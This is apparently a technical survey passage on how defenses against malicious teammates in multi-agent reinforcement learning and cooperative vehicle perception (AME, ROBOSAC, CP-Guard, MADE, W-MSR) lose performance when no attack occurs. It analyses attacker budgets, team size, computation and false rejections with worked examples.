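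The paper shows these results in graphs without printed values, so readers can't calculate exactly how much each reduction in k lowered the clean reward. The scores under attack cover only the agent the attacker targeted, so a break-even rate based on them would be too low for the team, as in the earlier nine-agent example.

Whether k = 2 is a good balance also depends on how often two attackers appear. The break-even formula can compare two budgets if the more cautious one is treated as the defended team. Suppose a team with at most one attacker scores 95 at k = 3 and 90 at k = 2, while a team with two attackers scores 60 at k = 3 and 85 at k = 2. Choosing k = 2 loses 5 points when there is at most one attacker and gains 25 when there are two, so it has the higher average score only if two attackers are present in more than 5 / (5 + 25), or about 17%, of runs.

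### Whether the worst-case budget is too cautious

Several of the 2022 results suggest that AME can withstand more attackers than its certificate covers. With k = 2, the certificate covers up to two attackers, but AME also outperformed the undefended and adversarially trained agents against three, when only 10 of the 28 pairs contain no attacker.

A version of AME that needs less computation gives similar evidence. The agent runs the policy on a random sample of the 28 pairs, which makes the certificate probabilistic. If it samples only one pair, there is no vote, and with two attackers the pair has a 15/28, or 54%, chance of being honest. Even so, the agent earned much more under attack in FoodCollector than an undefended one. Reading only two messages at a time seems to provide considerable protection by itself.

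The widest margin came from a digit-recognition task. Nine agents each see a small patch of a handwritten digit, move around the image for five steps, and exchange learned messages before they name the digit. Sun and colleagues replaced six of the eight messages an agent received with random ones. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of messages then contained no random message, yet AME with k = 2 still classified digits well, while the undefended team's accuracy dropped considerably.

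These results are a weak reason to lower the budget against a capable attacker. Random messages don't push the vote in one direction, so their effects can cancel out. An attacker who coordinated the other 27 pairs could choose the answer. The comparison with three attackers also sets a low bar, because the undefended agents sometimes did worse under strong attacks than agents that never communicated. Sun and colleagues trained their strongest attackers with reinforcement learning, which may not find the most damaging messages.

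A worst-case budget is meant for attackers stronger than those in the tests, and such attackers can appear later. ROBOSAC, for example, did well against the attacks of 2023, but in 2026 the Pretend Benign attack passed its test almost every time on one detector. A smaller budget is easier to justify when the main concern is faulty sensors and radios, because their errors are more like the random messages in the digit task.

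### Probing for the number of attackers

A team could avoid a fixed guess by estimating the number of attackers as it goes. ROBOSAC has a procedure for this, and it needs one because it too depends on a budget. If η is the fraction of teammates who are attackers and the receiver wants a group of s honest ones, Li and colleagues calculate the chance of finding such a group within N tries as

1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N.

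With one attacker among five teammates, groups of three, and seven tries, as in the earlier worked example, the formula gives 99%.

The formula overestimates the chance of finding an honest group in a small team because it treats each teammate in a group as an independent draw. Five teammates form five possible groups of four, and if one teammate is an attacker, only one of those groups is honest. The chance of picking it on each try is therefore 20%, but the formula gives 41%. For the nine tries in the 2023 tests, the formula gives a 99% chance of finding an honest group of four. The receiver succeeded in 89% of frames, close to the 87% expected from the exact count.

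Assuming too many or too few attackers can lower AP. If the receiver prepares for one attacker and there are none, it reads messages from three teammates instead of five and loses 3.3 AP. If it prepares for one and there are two, only one of the ten possible groups of three teammates is honest, and seven tries find it about 52% of the time. Blending the scores as in the worked example gives an AP of about 71, compared with 77.3 for one attacker, so underestimating by one attacker would lower AP by about 6 points.

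Li and colleagues' procedure first assumes that there are no attackers, so the receiver tests all five teammates together. If the result agrees well enough with its own view, the receiver concludes that nobody is attacking and uses all five. Otherwise it tries groups of four, then three, and so on. If a group of three passes, at least three teammates are honest, but an honest group of four might still exist that the receiver hasn't drawn. The receiver therefore keeps trying groups of four until it reaches a limit calculated from the formula.

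They tested this on one vehicle in one scene, repeating the test ten times for each number of attackers:

| Attackers among 5 teammates | True fraction | Average estimate | Average groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 37.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 77 |

The average error never exceeded 0.02. But with five teammates, each estimate can be off only by multiples of 0.2, so an average error of 0.02 means that one run in ten counted one attacker too many. That is close to the exact probability, 13%, that nine tries all miss the only honest group of four. Overcounting keeps the team safe but leaves an honest teammate unused.

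The row with no attackers is the most relevant to the clean cost, and it is encouraging because the receiver accepted everyone after a single test. However, only one group of five is possible, so ten repeats on the same opening frame amount to one observation. If honest teammates report many objects that the receiver can't see, the full group could fail the test, and the receiver would then search for attackers when there are none.

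Li and colleagues also assume that the fraction of attackers stays fixed. An attacker who sends honest messages during the probe and corrupted ones afterward would make the estimate too low.

### Searching without an estimate

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the estimate with a search. The receiver splits its teammates into two random groups and compares each group's combined result with its own. It accepts everyone in a group that passes and splits a group that fails, continuing until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest teammates. The search determines the number of attackers, so nobody has to supply it.

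This helps in clean runs. If both groups pass, the receiver accepts the whole team after two checks. If an honest group fails by mistake, the receiver checks its members again in smaller groups and excludes only those who fail alone.

With five teammates, the group-splitting search took an average of 4.79 checks for one attacker, 6.60 for two, 7.59 for three and 8 for four. ROBOSAC averaged 4.89, 10.36, 8.29 and 4.73, but *CP-uniGuard*, a 2025 extension of the method, makes clear that ROBOSAC had been told the fraction of attackers. ROBOSAC was also much less predictable. One of its searches took 46 checks, while the group-splitting search never took more than eight. Checking five teammates individually would always take five checks, so splitting saves few checks in a team this small. It should help more in large teams with few attackers, where one check can clear many vehicles.

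Finding every honest teammate can also improve the team's score. Against one tested attack, *CP-uniGuard* reached an AP of 80.4, compared with 77.9 for ROBOSAC. Part of the difference is probably because *CP-uniGuard* used all four honest teammates, while ROBOSAC searched for only three.

The search still depends on a threshold for how much agreement counts as a pass. Hu and colleagues varied this threshold in a segmentation task under attack, where a vehicle scored 37.09 alone and 40.45 with a fully honest team. At a threshold of 0.08, the defended vehicle scored 39.34. At 0.15, it rejected so many honest teammates that it scored 37.52, barely better than alone. At 0.02, it accepted the attacker and scored 25.97. A designer who no longer has to guess the number of attackers can lose just as much by choosing the wrong threshold.

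*CP-uniGuard* adjusts the threshold during use. The receiver keeps recent agreement scores in two lists, one for groups it accepted and one for groups it rejected, and moves the threshold toward a point between the two sets of scores. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.5 gave an AP between 79.3 and 80.2, while a starting value of 0.8 gave 76.7. The receiver's own decisions determine which list each score goes in, so a series of mistakes could push the threshold in the wrong direction.

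### Updating the estimate from frame to frame

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of attackers from a running record of passed and failed checks. It also drops the assumption that the receiver's own sensors are reliable. The method compares the detected objects with those from the last trusted frame, rather than comparing messages with the receiver's own view. It assumes that the first frame is correct.

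Road scenes change little between frames. In tests, the similarity between consecutive frames averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 with one. The receiver first combines everyone's messages and compares the result with the trusted frame. If the similarity is at least 0.35, it uses the result. Otherwise it splits the vehicles, including itself, into two groups and checks each group against the trusted frame.

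The estimate relies on the fact that one attacker is enough to make a group fail. If the receiver splits the vehicles at random, each attacker has a one-half chance of being outside a given group, so a group avoids all k attackers with probability 1/2^k (k here is the number of attackers, not the ablation size). Reversing this gives

estimated attackers = log₂(total checks / passed checks).

If a quarter of the checks pass, the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2.

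After the first random split, the receiver puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group, as many as its current estimate of the number of attackers, and the supposedly honest vehicles in the other. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, both groups fail the check, and the estimate rises. If the estimate is high enough to include every attacker, the second group passes and the estimate falls. The estimate therefore settles around the true value. Yu and colleagues prove this convergence, but their proof assumes the checks are correct.

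With five vehicles, the method identified every attacker, typically within two to four frames. With 15 vehicles it took about 100 frames (20 seconds at the dataset's five frames per second), and with 20 it took up to 500 (100 seconds). Many cars don't stay near each other that long. Until the estimate settles, the receiver uses data only from vehicles that have passed at least one check, so it may leave out some honest ones until they pass.

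The method also wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles when two of the five vehicles were attackers, because the estimate sometimes looked stable before every honest vehicle had passed a check. The supplement to *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) reports rates between 4% and 11% in tests with other settings. With three honest vehicles per run, a 6% rate would mean excluding one about every six runs. The exclusion can last because the receiver stops checking once it treats the estimate as settled.

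According to the abstract, the defense restores precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of pre-attack levels, but the detailed results show that these figures are the share of the lost AP recovered. For one detector at the 0.5 overlap requirement, AP was 80.7 with all vehicles honest, 17.0 under attack without the defense and 68.9 with it. A vehicle on its own scored 56.4, so the defended team kept about half of the original gain from communication. Part of the loss is due to the absence of the honest data that the two attackers would have supplied.

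Yu and colleagues had at least one attacker in every test of the estimate, so the performance lost when there are no attackers remains unmeasured. This loss may well be small, because a similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.35 needed to use everyone's messages. The trusted frame also includes objects that only teammates could see, so honest reports of hidden objects should be less likely to look suspicious than under ROBOSAC's test. A sudden change in the scene could still trigger a false alarm.

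All of these estimates count only the attackers whose messages cause visible disagreement. Against Pretend Benign, a receiver probing with ROBOSAC's test could therefore conclude there were no attackers and trust the whole team. AME's budget doesn't have this weakness, because the vote limits a corrupted message's influence whether or not the agent recognizes it. Estimating the number of attackers is a good way to reduce the performance lost when there is no attack, provided attacks are easy to detect, but a fixed budget is safer when they might not be.

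### Removing suspects before the vote

Sun and colleagues suggest combining detection with voting. The agent first runs a policy with k = 1 on each message separately and measures how far the resulting action is from the median. It discards the messages that produce the largest deviations and votes on the rest. In a test over 20 episodes with two attackers and six honest agents, the attackers' messages produced clearly larger deviations. An honest teammate's message could also produce a large deviation if it contains information that nobody else has.

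In a team of 30, each agent receives 29 messages, and the largest k for three attackers is 5. If the agent correctly removes one attacker, it has 28 messages and two attackers left, and k can rise to 8. In a small team, removing an attacker does not always raise k. With eight messages, removing one of two attackers raises k from 2 to 3, but removing one of three leaves it at 1.

Removing the wrong message does more harm here than in ordinary filtering. If the agent in the 30-member team removes an honest message instead, three attackers remain among 28 messages, and k should stay at 5. At k = 8, only 35% of the sets would be fully honest, so the agent would lose the certificate as well as the honest message.

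## Working out how the loss changes with team size

Against three attackers, an AME agent can read one of its eight messages at a time in a team of nine, and five of its 29 in a team of 30. Larger teams therefore seem to lose less to the defense if the number of attackers stays the same. If the number of attackers grows in proportion to the team, the number of messages an agent can read at once soon stops growing.

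### A fixed number of attackers or a fixed fraction

Suppose an agent receives M messages, C of them corrupted. AME requires more than half of the possible sets of k messages to be fully honest. The honest share of the sets is a product of C factors:

(M − k)/M · (M − k − 1)/(M − 1) · … · (M − k − C + 1)/(M − C + 1).

Each factor is the chance that a set also leaves out the next attacker. If C stays fixed while M grows, every factor approaches 1 − k/M, so the condition becomes (1 − k/M)^C > 1/2, or

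k/M < 1 − 2^(−1/C).

The share of messages an agent can read at once therefore approaches 50% for one attacker, 29% for two and 21% for three.

If attackers instead make up a fixed fraction η of the senders, it is easier to imagine picking the k messages one by one. In a large team each pick is honest with probability 1 − η, so the condition is (1 − η)^k > 1/2, or

k < ln 2 / −ln(1 − η).

M no longer appears, so the limit is the same however many messages an agent receives. It can read at most six at once with 10% attackers, two with 25%, and only one above 29%. Small teams do slightly worse than this limit, because each honest message picked leaves fewer honest ones to choose from.

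The exact condition gives these values for the largest k:

| Messages received | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 10% attackers | 25% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 49 | 29 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

The threat determines which columns apply. An attacker who has hijacked two cars still controls only two when the road gets busier. A security flaw in one manufacturer's software, or a sensor with a steady failure rate, affects a fraction of all cars.

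M is also the number of messages that reach one receiver, and this number may grow more slowly than the team. Jiang tested swarms of 10 to 200 aircraft, but enlarged the map as the swarm grew and gave each aircraft data on only its nearest reachable teammates.

### How many teammates must know a fact

An agent that reads only a few messages at a time can still use the information in the others, because it votes over all the sets of messages. In InventoryManager, where all messages reflect the same customer demand, an average of six out of 100 messages is imprecise, but the median of all such averages should be close to the average of all 100. The loss without an attack could then stay small. Some loss may remain because the policy learned to act on six messages and may be more cautious than an agent with 100 needs to be.

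Voting helps much less when only one teammate knows a fact. That teammate's message appears in k/M of the sets, and AME's condition always keeps this fraction below half. With continuous actions, the median stays within the range of actions suggested by the sets without that message. AME can't distinguish a single false message from a single true one that nobody else confirms, so it limits the influence of both.

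With a budget of two attackers, a fact needs about three witnesses to reach a majority of the sets. At least one of the three appears in nearly two thirds of the sets, both when the agent receives eight messages and reads two at a time and when it receives 100 and reads 29. With a budget of 10% and 100 messages, a fact needs 11 witnesses. A pedestrian behind a truck gains no witnesses when 50 more cars join the network elsewhere on the road, so a growing team with a fractional budget can become less able to use the truck's warning.

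When agents choose among separate actions, fewer witnesses may be enough if the uninformed suggestions are split among several actions. Sun and colleagues found that AME still made good use of honest messages in FoodCollector, where much of the information is unique. One likely reason is that each agent keeps the latest message from every teammate, so it accumulates sightings of its food during an episode.

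### The computation needed for a vote

Because AME votes over every set of k messages, each agent must evaluate its policy 36 times per step in a team of ten with k = 2, and 118,755 times per step in a team of 30 with k = 5.

The number of message sets grows fastest when the number of attackers is fixed, because k then rises with the team. With 100 messages, two attackers give k = 29 and about 10^25 sets, whereas with 10% attackers k stops rising at six, which gives about 1.2 billion. The total time also depends on how long each evaluation takes. The FoodCollector policy has only two hidden layers of 64 units, so a graphics processor could handle 118,755 evaluations quickly. ROBOSAC's vehicle detector takes 27 milliseconds to process a group's messages, so the same number of evaluations would take 53 minutes if run one after another.

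An agent can reduce this work by voting over a random sample of the sets. With continuous actions, the guarantee then holds at a given step if more than half of the sampled sets are honest. In the 30-agent team with three attackers, 55% of all sets are honest, so the chance of drawing an honest majority is 55% with one set, about 86% with 101 and about 99.97% with 1,001. With discrete actions, the guarantee gets stronger as the winning action gets more votes, because it becomes less likely that all of those votes came from sets with a corrupted message.

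These probabilities apply to a single step. Sun and colleagues criticize an earlier image classification method because its probability of being right would fall over a sequence of decisions, but their own sampled version has the same weakness. Over a FoodCollector episode of 200 steps, the maximum length, the guarantee has about a 94% chance of holding at every step with 1,001 sets per step, and practically no chance with 101. Raising the chance to 99% would take about 1,300 sets per step, which is roughly 1% of the computation of a full vote.

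Sampling works less well when only a narrow majority of the sets are honest. With 100 messages, two attackers and k = 29, just 50.2% of the sets are honest, and the agent would need to sample more than 900,000 sets to reach the same 99%. Reading 25 messages at a time instead raises the honest share to 56% and reduces the number of samples needed to about 1,000. So an agent in a large team can avoid most of the computation by reading slightly fewer messages at a time than the certificate allows.

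### The time needed to find an honest group

ROBOSAC's computation grows for a different reason. Large honest groups are hard to find by chance. Solving the earlier formula for N gives the number of draws a receiver needs to find s honest teammates with probability p when a fraction η of its teammates are attackers:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − (1 − η)^s].

For 20% attackers and a 99% chance of success, the results are:

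| Honest teammates wanted | Chance per draw | Draws needed | Time at 27 ms per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 7 | 0.19 s |
| 10 | 11% | 41 | 1.1 s |
| 20 | 1.2% | 398 | 10.7 s |

Li and colleagues treat the 200 milliseconds between frames as enough time for seven draws. This is slightly optimistic, because the receiver's own detections take another 17 milliseconds, which brings the total to 206. Most searches end early, but finding 20 honest teammates would still take an average of 87 draws, or 2.3 seconds.

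The formula can greatly underestimate the number of draws needed when the group makes up most of the team. If the receiver draws groups of 20 from 25 teammates, five of whom are attackers, only one of the 53,130 possible groups is entirely honest, and a 99% chance of finding it takes about 245,000 draws. With 100 teammates and 20 attackers, the same chance of finding an honest group of 20 takes about 700 draws.

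With seven draws and 20% attackers, the receiver can therefore count on finding an honest group of only about three teammates, whatever the team's size. If there is always exactly one attacker, seven draws are enough to find an honest group of about half the team, such as ten out of 20 teammates or 25 out of 50. AME shows the same pattern, although the limit here comes from computing time.

A receiver that reads only three teammates loses what the others would have added. In ROBOSAC's six-vehicle scene, the first three teammates raised AP by an average of 4.8 points each and the last two by about 1.7 each. If each further teammate added about two thirds as much as the one before, a receiver in a very large team would lose 29% of the communication gain by reading only three, compared with 18.5% in the six-vehicle scene. The 29% figure is a rough extrapolation from three scores at one intersection.

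If the team stays together, a receiver that has found its honest teammates can keep using them without searching again. Li and colleagues measured 36.8 frames per second in this case, compared with 14.2 when the receiver had to search in every frame. They also tried comparing each result with the previous frame's output, so the receiver didn't have to run a separate detection on its own data. This raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but lowered AP from 77.5 to 75.8.

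The group-splitting search of Hu and colleagues scales better when there are few attackers. They counted checks in teams of up to 100, and their figures for 100 agents work out to 5 to 10 checks per attacker. With one attacker, that is far fewer checks than it would take to check every agent individually. With ten, the search would take 50 to 100 checks, so it might save nothing.

AP doesn't measure these delays, because a correct box counts the same whether it took a tenth of a second or a full second to compute. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 meters in the 1.1 seconds that 41 draws take. Testers who compare defenses at different team sizes should therefore either report the delay alongside AP or score each detection against the objects' positions at the time the detection becomes available.

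### How false rejections accumulate

A defense that checks teammates one at a time has more chances to make a mistake in a larger team. If it rejects each honest teammate with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that a receiver loses at least one of n honest teammates is 1 − 0.95^n. This is 23% for five teammates, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. But the expected share of honest teammates lost is 5% at every team size, and the actual share varies less from one moment to the next as the team grows.

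Whether the score depends on the 64% or the 5% is a matter of how the messages overlap. There are several possibilities for a receiver with 20 honest teammates:

- If the task fails unless every message gets through, the defense causes a failure 64% of the time. An example would be robots that may start moving only after all the others have confirmed that their aisles are clear.
- If each teammate contributes something different and the contributions add up, the receiver loses 5% of the communication gain on average, as it would in a team of any size.
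- If two teammates see every important object, the receiver misses a given object only when it rejects both, which happens 0.25% of the time. In this case a larger team can lose less, provided its new members add witnesses.

A designer could try to keep the overall chance of wrongly rejecting any teammate at 5%. With 20 teammates, that would mean lowering the false rejection rate to about 0.26% per teammate. A test that lenient would probably accept more attackers.

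Real errors are correlated. Noise in a receiver's own position makes all its teammates' reports look wrong at once, and half a meter of it led STTrust to reject every teammate. Such shared causes make a receiver less likely to lose at least one teammate, but much more likely to lose all of them. The rejection rate may also change with team size. A larger honest group may be more likely to fail ROBOSAC's test, while a defense that compares teammates with one another could become more accurate as more of them see the same places.

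False flags also matter less if the defense doesn't reject flagged messages. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a filter that detects suspicious messages and reconstructs them. They trained the reconstructor to return honest messages unchanged, so that it could tolerate the detector's errors. If this works perfectly, a falsely flagged message arrives intact, so the number of false flags in a large team hardly matters.

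### Missing tests of team size

None of the defense tests described so far measured clean scores at several team sizes with the defense held fixed. The tests of AME and ROBOSAC each used only one team size per task, and Hu and colleagues counted checks in larger teams without reporting how the score changed. In Jiang's sweep from 10 to 200 aircraft, training time rose from 0.5 to 5 hours and the time per step from 1.2 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the sweep didn't include success rates. Jiang's method also prepares the swarm for missing messages, not false ones.

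The scaling results for AME and ROBOSAC are therefore only arithmetic. They show how many messages a receiver can use at once and how long it needs, but not how many points it loses.

An experiment could fill this gap by running the undefended, defended and silent teams at each size without any attack, once with a budget of, say, two attackers at every size and again with a budget of 10%. The tester would also need to record how many teammates see each object. Adding agents to a map of fixed size increases overlap, while enlarging the map along with the team may leave overlap unchanged, so the two designs could lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger teams lose more.

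### Agreement in networks and robot swarms

Research on resilient consensus studies how agents can agree on a number when some of them send false values. It provides both proofs and a measurement of the loss when there are no attackers. A common method, W-MSR, assumes that each agent has at most f attackers among its neighbors. At each step, an agent discards up to f of the largest neighbor values above its own and up to f of the smallest below it, then averages the rest with its own.

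An agent that discards up to 2f values loses up to 40% of its messages if f is 2 and it has ten neighbors, but only up to 4% if it has 100. If f is instead 10% of the number of neighbors, the agent loses up to 20% however many neighbors it has. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) studies limits set as a fraction in this way. The agent's average still uses more messages as the neighborhood grows, unlike an AME suggestion, but this method works only for values that an agent can sort and average.

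Discarding even a small share of values can prevent agreement. In *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, Zhang and Sundaram (2011) constructed an all-honest network that never agrees. For f = 2, such a network could have two groups of ten agents, with each agent communicating with everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20. Each agent in the first group sees two values of 20 and discards them as the largest. The second group discards the 10s in the same way, so no agent ever changes its value. Plain averaging would bring the two groups to agreement.

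Making both groups larger doesn't help if each agent still has only two contacts in the other group. Zhang and Sundaram's results imply that an all-honest W-MSR team will always agree if, for any two separate groups, at least one has a member with at least f + 1 neighbors outside its own group. Plain averaging needs only one such neighbor, while 2f + 1 are enough to guarantee agreement under attack. A network that meets this last condition can keep growing if each new member connects to at least 2f + 1 existing ones, so a fixed budget f doesn't require more links per agent as the team grows.

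Teams can work with fewer links if they accept more computation or delay. Older algorithms need fewer links, but Zhang and Sundaram note that they require every agent to know the entire network and do much more computation. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) likewise describes W-MSR's stricter network condition as a tradeoff for a practical algorithm. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Yuan and Ishii (2022) let agents relay messages through their neighbors. The agents then need fewer direct links, but values from distant agents can arrive several steps late.

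Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, measured how long honest robots take to agree. Their 20 simulated robots drove over black and white tiles and estimated the proportion that were white. The W-MSR defense took longer than plain averaging to bring all the estimates within a set distance of one another. In a separate 1,000-second test with no faulty robots, both methods had average errors below 0.08. A tester who looked only at the final estimates could therefore have missed that the defense slowed agreement.

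They also tested a blockchain, a shared record in which robots stored their readings. It too took longer than plain averaging, although it used a different criterion for agreement. Some of the delay comes from a deposit that each robot must pay before submitting a reading. The swarm as a whole earned credit by solving about one computational puzzle per second, and each deposit cost the credit from eight puzzles. An average robot in a swarm of 20 would therefore need about 160 seconds to earn its first deposit, and at the same puzzle rate, one in a swarm of 100 would need about 800 seconds.

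After the first round, the blockchain method rejected any reading more than 0.2 from the current estimate, including honest ones. This made the swarm overestimate the proportion of white tiles. Adding a few faulty robots that always reported zero reduced the error. Strobel and colleagues used 20 robots throughout, so their results show that these defenses can slow an honest team, but not how the delay changes with team size.

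### Training with unreliable workers

Byzantine-robust learning deals with a related problem, in which many computers train one model together and some of them may send false updates. "Byzantine" means that a faulty or malicious participant can behave in any way. The defense combines the updates with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) sets a standard for such rules, which is that the expected squared distance between the combined update and the honest average should be at most c·δ·ρ². Here δ is the fraction of Byzantine workers, ρ measures how much honest updates differ, and c is a constant. The bound doesn't depend on the number of workers, so with a fixed fraction of attackers, the permitted error stays above zero however many workers there are, much as AME's k stops growing.

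The bound also depends on how similar the honest workers are. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that when workers have different kinds of data, existing rules can fail to converge even if no worker is malicious. An honest worker with unusual data looks like an outlier, just as an honest car does when it reports something no other car can see. Adding only workers with common kinds of data wouldn't fix this.

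The proposed remedy, bucketing, averages updates within small random groups before applying the robust rule, so that unusual honest updates stand out less. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so with 10% attackers and groups of five, up to half of the averages could be corrupt. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that bucketing and a similar method, which mixes each update with its nearest neighbors, improve results on varied data but require more computation and can lower the fraction of attackers that the rule tolerates.

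## Finding which part of a defense causes the loss

Clean performance loss is a single number, but most defenses combine several mechanisms, any of which could cause it. A designer who knows which mechanism is responsible can sometimes remove or loosen it without giving up much protection.

### Testing the parts separately

The basic procedure is to start with the undefended team and switch on one part of the defense at a time in clean runs, using the same trained agents and starting positions. The separate losses may not add up to the total because two parts may reject the same honest message, so the tester should also run the full defense with each part switched off in turn.

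Another useful run gives the defense perfect knowledge of which messages are bad. In a clean run none are, so this version accepts every message, but it keeps the rest of the defense, such as its network architecture or a limit on how many messages an agent reads at once. If P0 is the score of this version, the clean cost splits into two parts:

U0 − D0 = (U0 − P0) + (P0 − D0).

The loss, U0 − D0, has two parts. U0 − P0 is the loss that remains even when the defense judges every message correctly, and P0 − D0 is the loss from misjudging honest messages. If U0 = 90, P0 = 88 and D0 = 83, a better detector could recover at most 5 of the 7 points lost.

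Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of *MADE*, a vehicle defense, in this way. MADE checks each teammate with two tests. The match test compares the objects that the receiver detects alone with those it detects after adding the teammate's feature map, and penalizes objects whose position shifts or whose detection confidence drops. The reconstruction test uses a neural network trained on the changes that honest teammates cause in the receiver's feature map. The network reproduces familiar changes well, so a large error in reproducing a teammate's change is suspicious.

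These are the clean AP scores at an overlap requirement of 0.5. V2X-Sim is a simulated dataset, with four vehicles per scene in this test. DAIR-V2X comes from real roads and pairs one vehicle with one roadside unit.

| Defense | V2X-Sim | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 64.97 |
| Match test only | 61.91 | 64.87 |
| Reconstruction test only | 60.38 | 60.16 |
| Both tests (MADE) | 61.10 | 60.58 |
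| ROBOSAC | 59.54 | 64.97 |
| Receiver alone | 49.56 | 59.43 |

The last row comes from runs in which every teammate was an attacker and the testers removed them all. With perfect knowledge, the clean score equals the undefended score on both datasets, so all of MADE's loss in clean score comes from misjudging honest teammates.

On DAIR-V2X, the reconstruction test causes nearly all of the loss. With both tests, MADE loses 4.39 of the 5.54 points that the roadside unit adds, or 79% of the communication gain, while the match test alone loses about 2%. Adding the reconstruction test lowers the clean score by 4.29 points and raises the score under the strongest attack by only 0.33, so it has a net benefit only if attacks occur in more than 93% of runs. Under the weakest attack, it raises the score by 1.34 points, and the break-even rate is still 76%.

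MADE's results under attack do not reveal this problem. It scored 59.28 under the strongest attack on DAIR-V2X, 0.15 below ideal removal, but the roadside unit is the only teammate, so a defense that always rejected it would match ideal removal exactly. The same caution applies to STTrust's perfect recovery on V2V4Real, a real-road dataset with two vehicles. In tests by Lin and colleagues on that dataset, the receiver scored 0.55 alone and 0.53 with an honest teammate, so rejecting everyone would have been the best policy even without an attack.

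Zhao and colleagues also report the clean ROBOSAC run missing from the 2023 paper that introduced the method. On V2X-Sim, ROBOSAC lost 2.28 of the 12.26 points that communication added, or 19%. This is close to the earlier estimate of 18.5%, although that came from a larger team.

### Why the false rejection rate can mislead

MADE sets its cutoffs to limit false alarms to 5%. For each test, it compares a teammate's result with results from known honest teammates. The match test on V2X-Sim uses 2,800 of these results. If 55 of them are at least as suspicious as the teammate's, the teammate's p-value is (1 + 55) / (1 + 2,800), or 2%. MADE rejects a teammate if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. This rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, keeps the second test from doubling the number of false alarms.

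The 5% limit depends on new honest teammates resembling the known ones. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the limit harder to meet by calibrating on scenes with two or three vehicles and testing on scenes with four. MADE rejected 5.5% to 7.6% of honest teammates, so it still controlled false alarms fairly well. The match test alone rejected 12% to 15%, and the reconstruction test alone rejected 1.5% to 2.5%.

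Without an attack, the reconstruction test lowered AP more than the match test did, although it seems the safer of the two by this measure. Removing one random teammate from the full V2X-Sim team lowered AP by 2.06 points. At that rate, false rejections should have lowered AP by 0.8 to 0.9 points with the match test and by 0.1 to 0.2 points with the reconstruction test. The measured losses were about zero with the match test and 1.44 points with the reconstruction test.

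The designs of the tests may explain this. The match test ignores new objects, so an honest teammate can report any number of hidden cars and still pass. The teammates it rejects would then mostly be those with little to add. A teammate that adds a lot of information also changes the feature map a lot, and the reconstruction test may flag that change as unusual. If so, it would reject the most useful teammates.

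The V2X-Sim evidence for this is weak. When Zhao and colleagues varied how heavily the match test weighs shifted boxes, the clean score varied between 60.0 and 61.9 with no clear pattern, so differences of about a point may be noise. On DAIR-V2X, the same variation changed the score by only 0.2 points, so the loss of more than 4 points there is much more convincing. Zhao and colleagues did not publish false rejection rates for DAIR-V2X. Rejecting the roadside unit in a random 5% of frames would have lowered the score by about 0.3 points, so the defense must have rejected the unit far more often or in the frames where its data mattered most.

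A tester can check directly which part of a defense causes the loss by recording which honest messages each part rejects, restoring them, and scoring the same frames again. The change in score shows what those messages would have added.

### How a vote treats a lone witness

Voting can lose information even when no test rejects anything. In AME, a message from the only teammate that has seen the agent's food reaches k/M of the sets, the same share as a message from a single attacker. A vote that overrides the attacker's message can therefore also override the teammate's.

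With eight messages and k = 2, the witness influences 7 of the 28 votes, or 25%. It can still win if the other 21 are split. For example, if they spread evenly over eight directions of movement, no direction gets more than three of them, and the agent goes toward the food. But all 21 suggestions come from the same policy with the same observations and history, so they may well agree on where to search next, in which case the witness loses by 21 votes to 7.

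A win for the witness is not certified either, because AME's guarantee against two attackers requires 14 votes. A single attacker could win the same way, with seven votes when the honest votes are split.

To measure how much of AME's performance loss when there is no attack comes from the vote, the tester runs the undefended team, then the ablated policy acting on one random set of k messages per step, and then the full vote. The drop from the first run to the second is the loss from reading fewer messages, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of voting.

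Voting can lower the score when one teammate, the witness, has unique information. An agent that reads one random pair per step has a 76% chance of reading the witness's message at least once in five steps, but one that votes may never act on it, because the same 21 votes can defeat it every time.

Published measurements of AME's performance loss without an attack differ. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, found that AME performed badly in this setting and attributed this to the vote blocking information that only one agent has. Their tasks contain a lot of such information. In Treasure Hunt, each of five agents knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it must direct a teammate there. With four incoming messages and one attacker, AME's majority condition allows only k = 1, which would give the treasure's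 owner one vote in four.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no such loss in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*. They added AME to two communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, in four tasks, including a StarCraft battle and a traffic junction. The clean win rate rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points in all eight cases. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so these small gains may be due to chance, but a large loss would have been visible.

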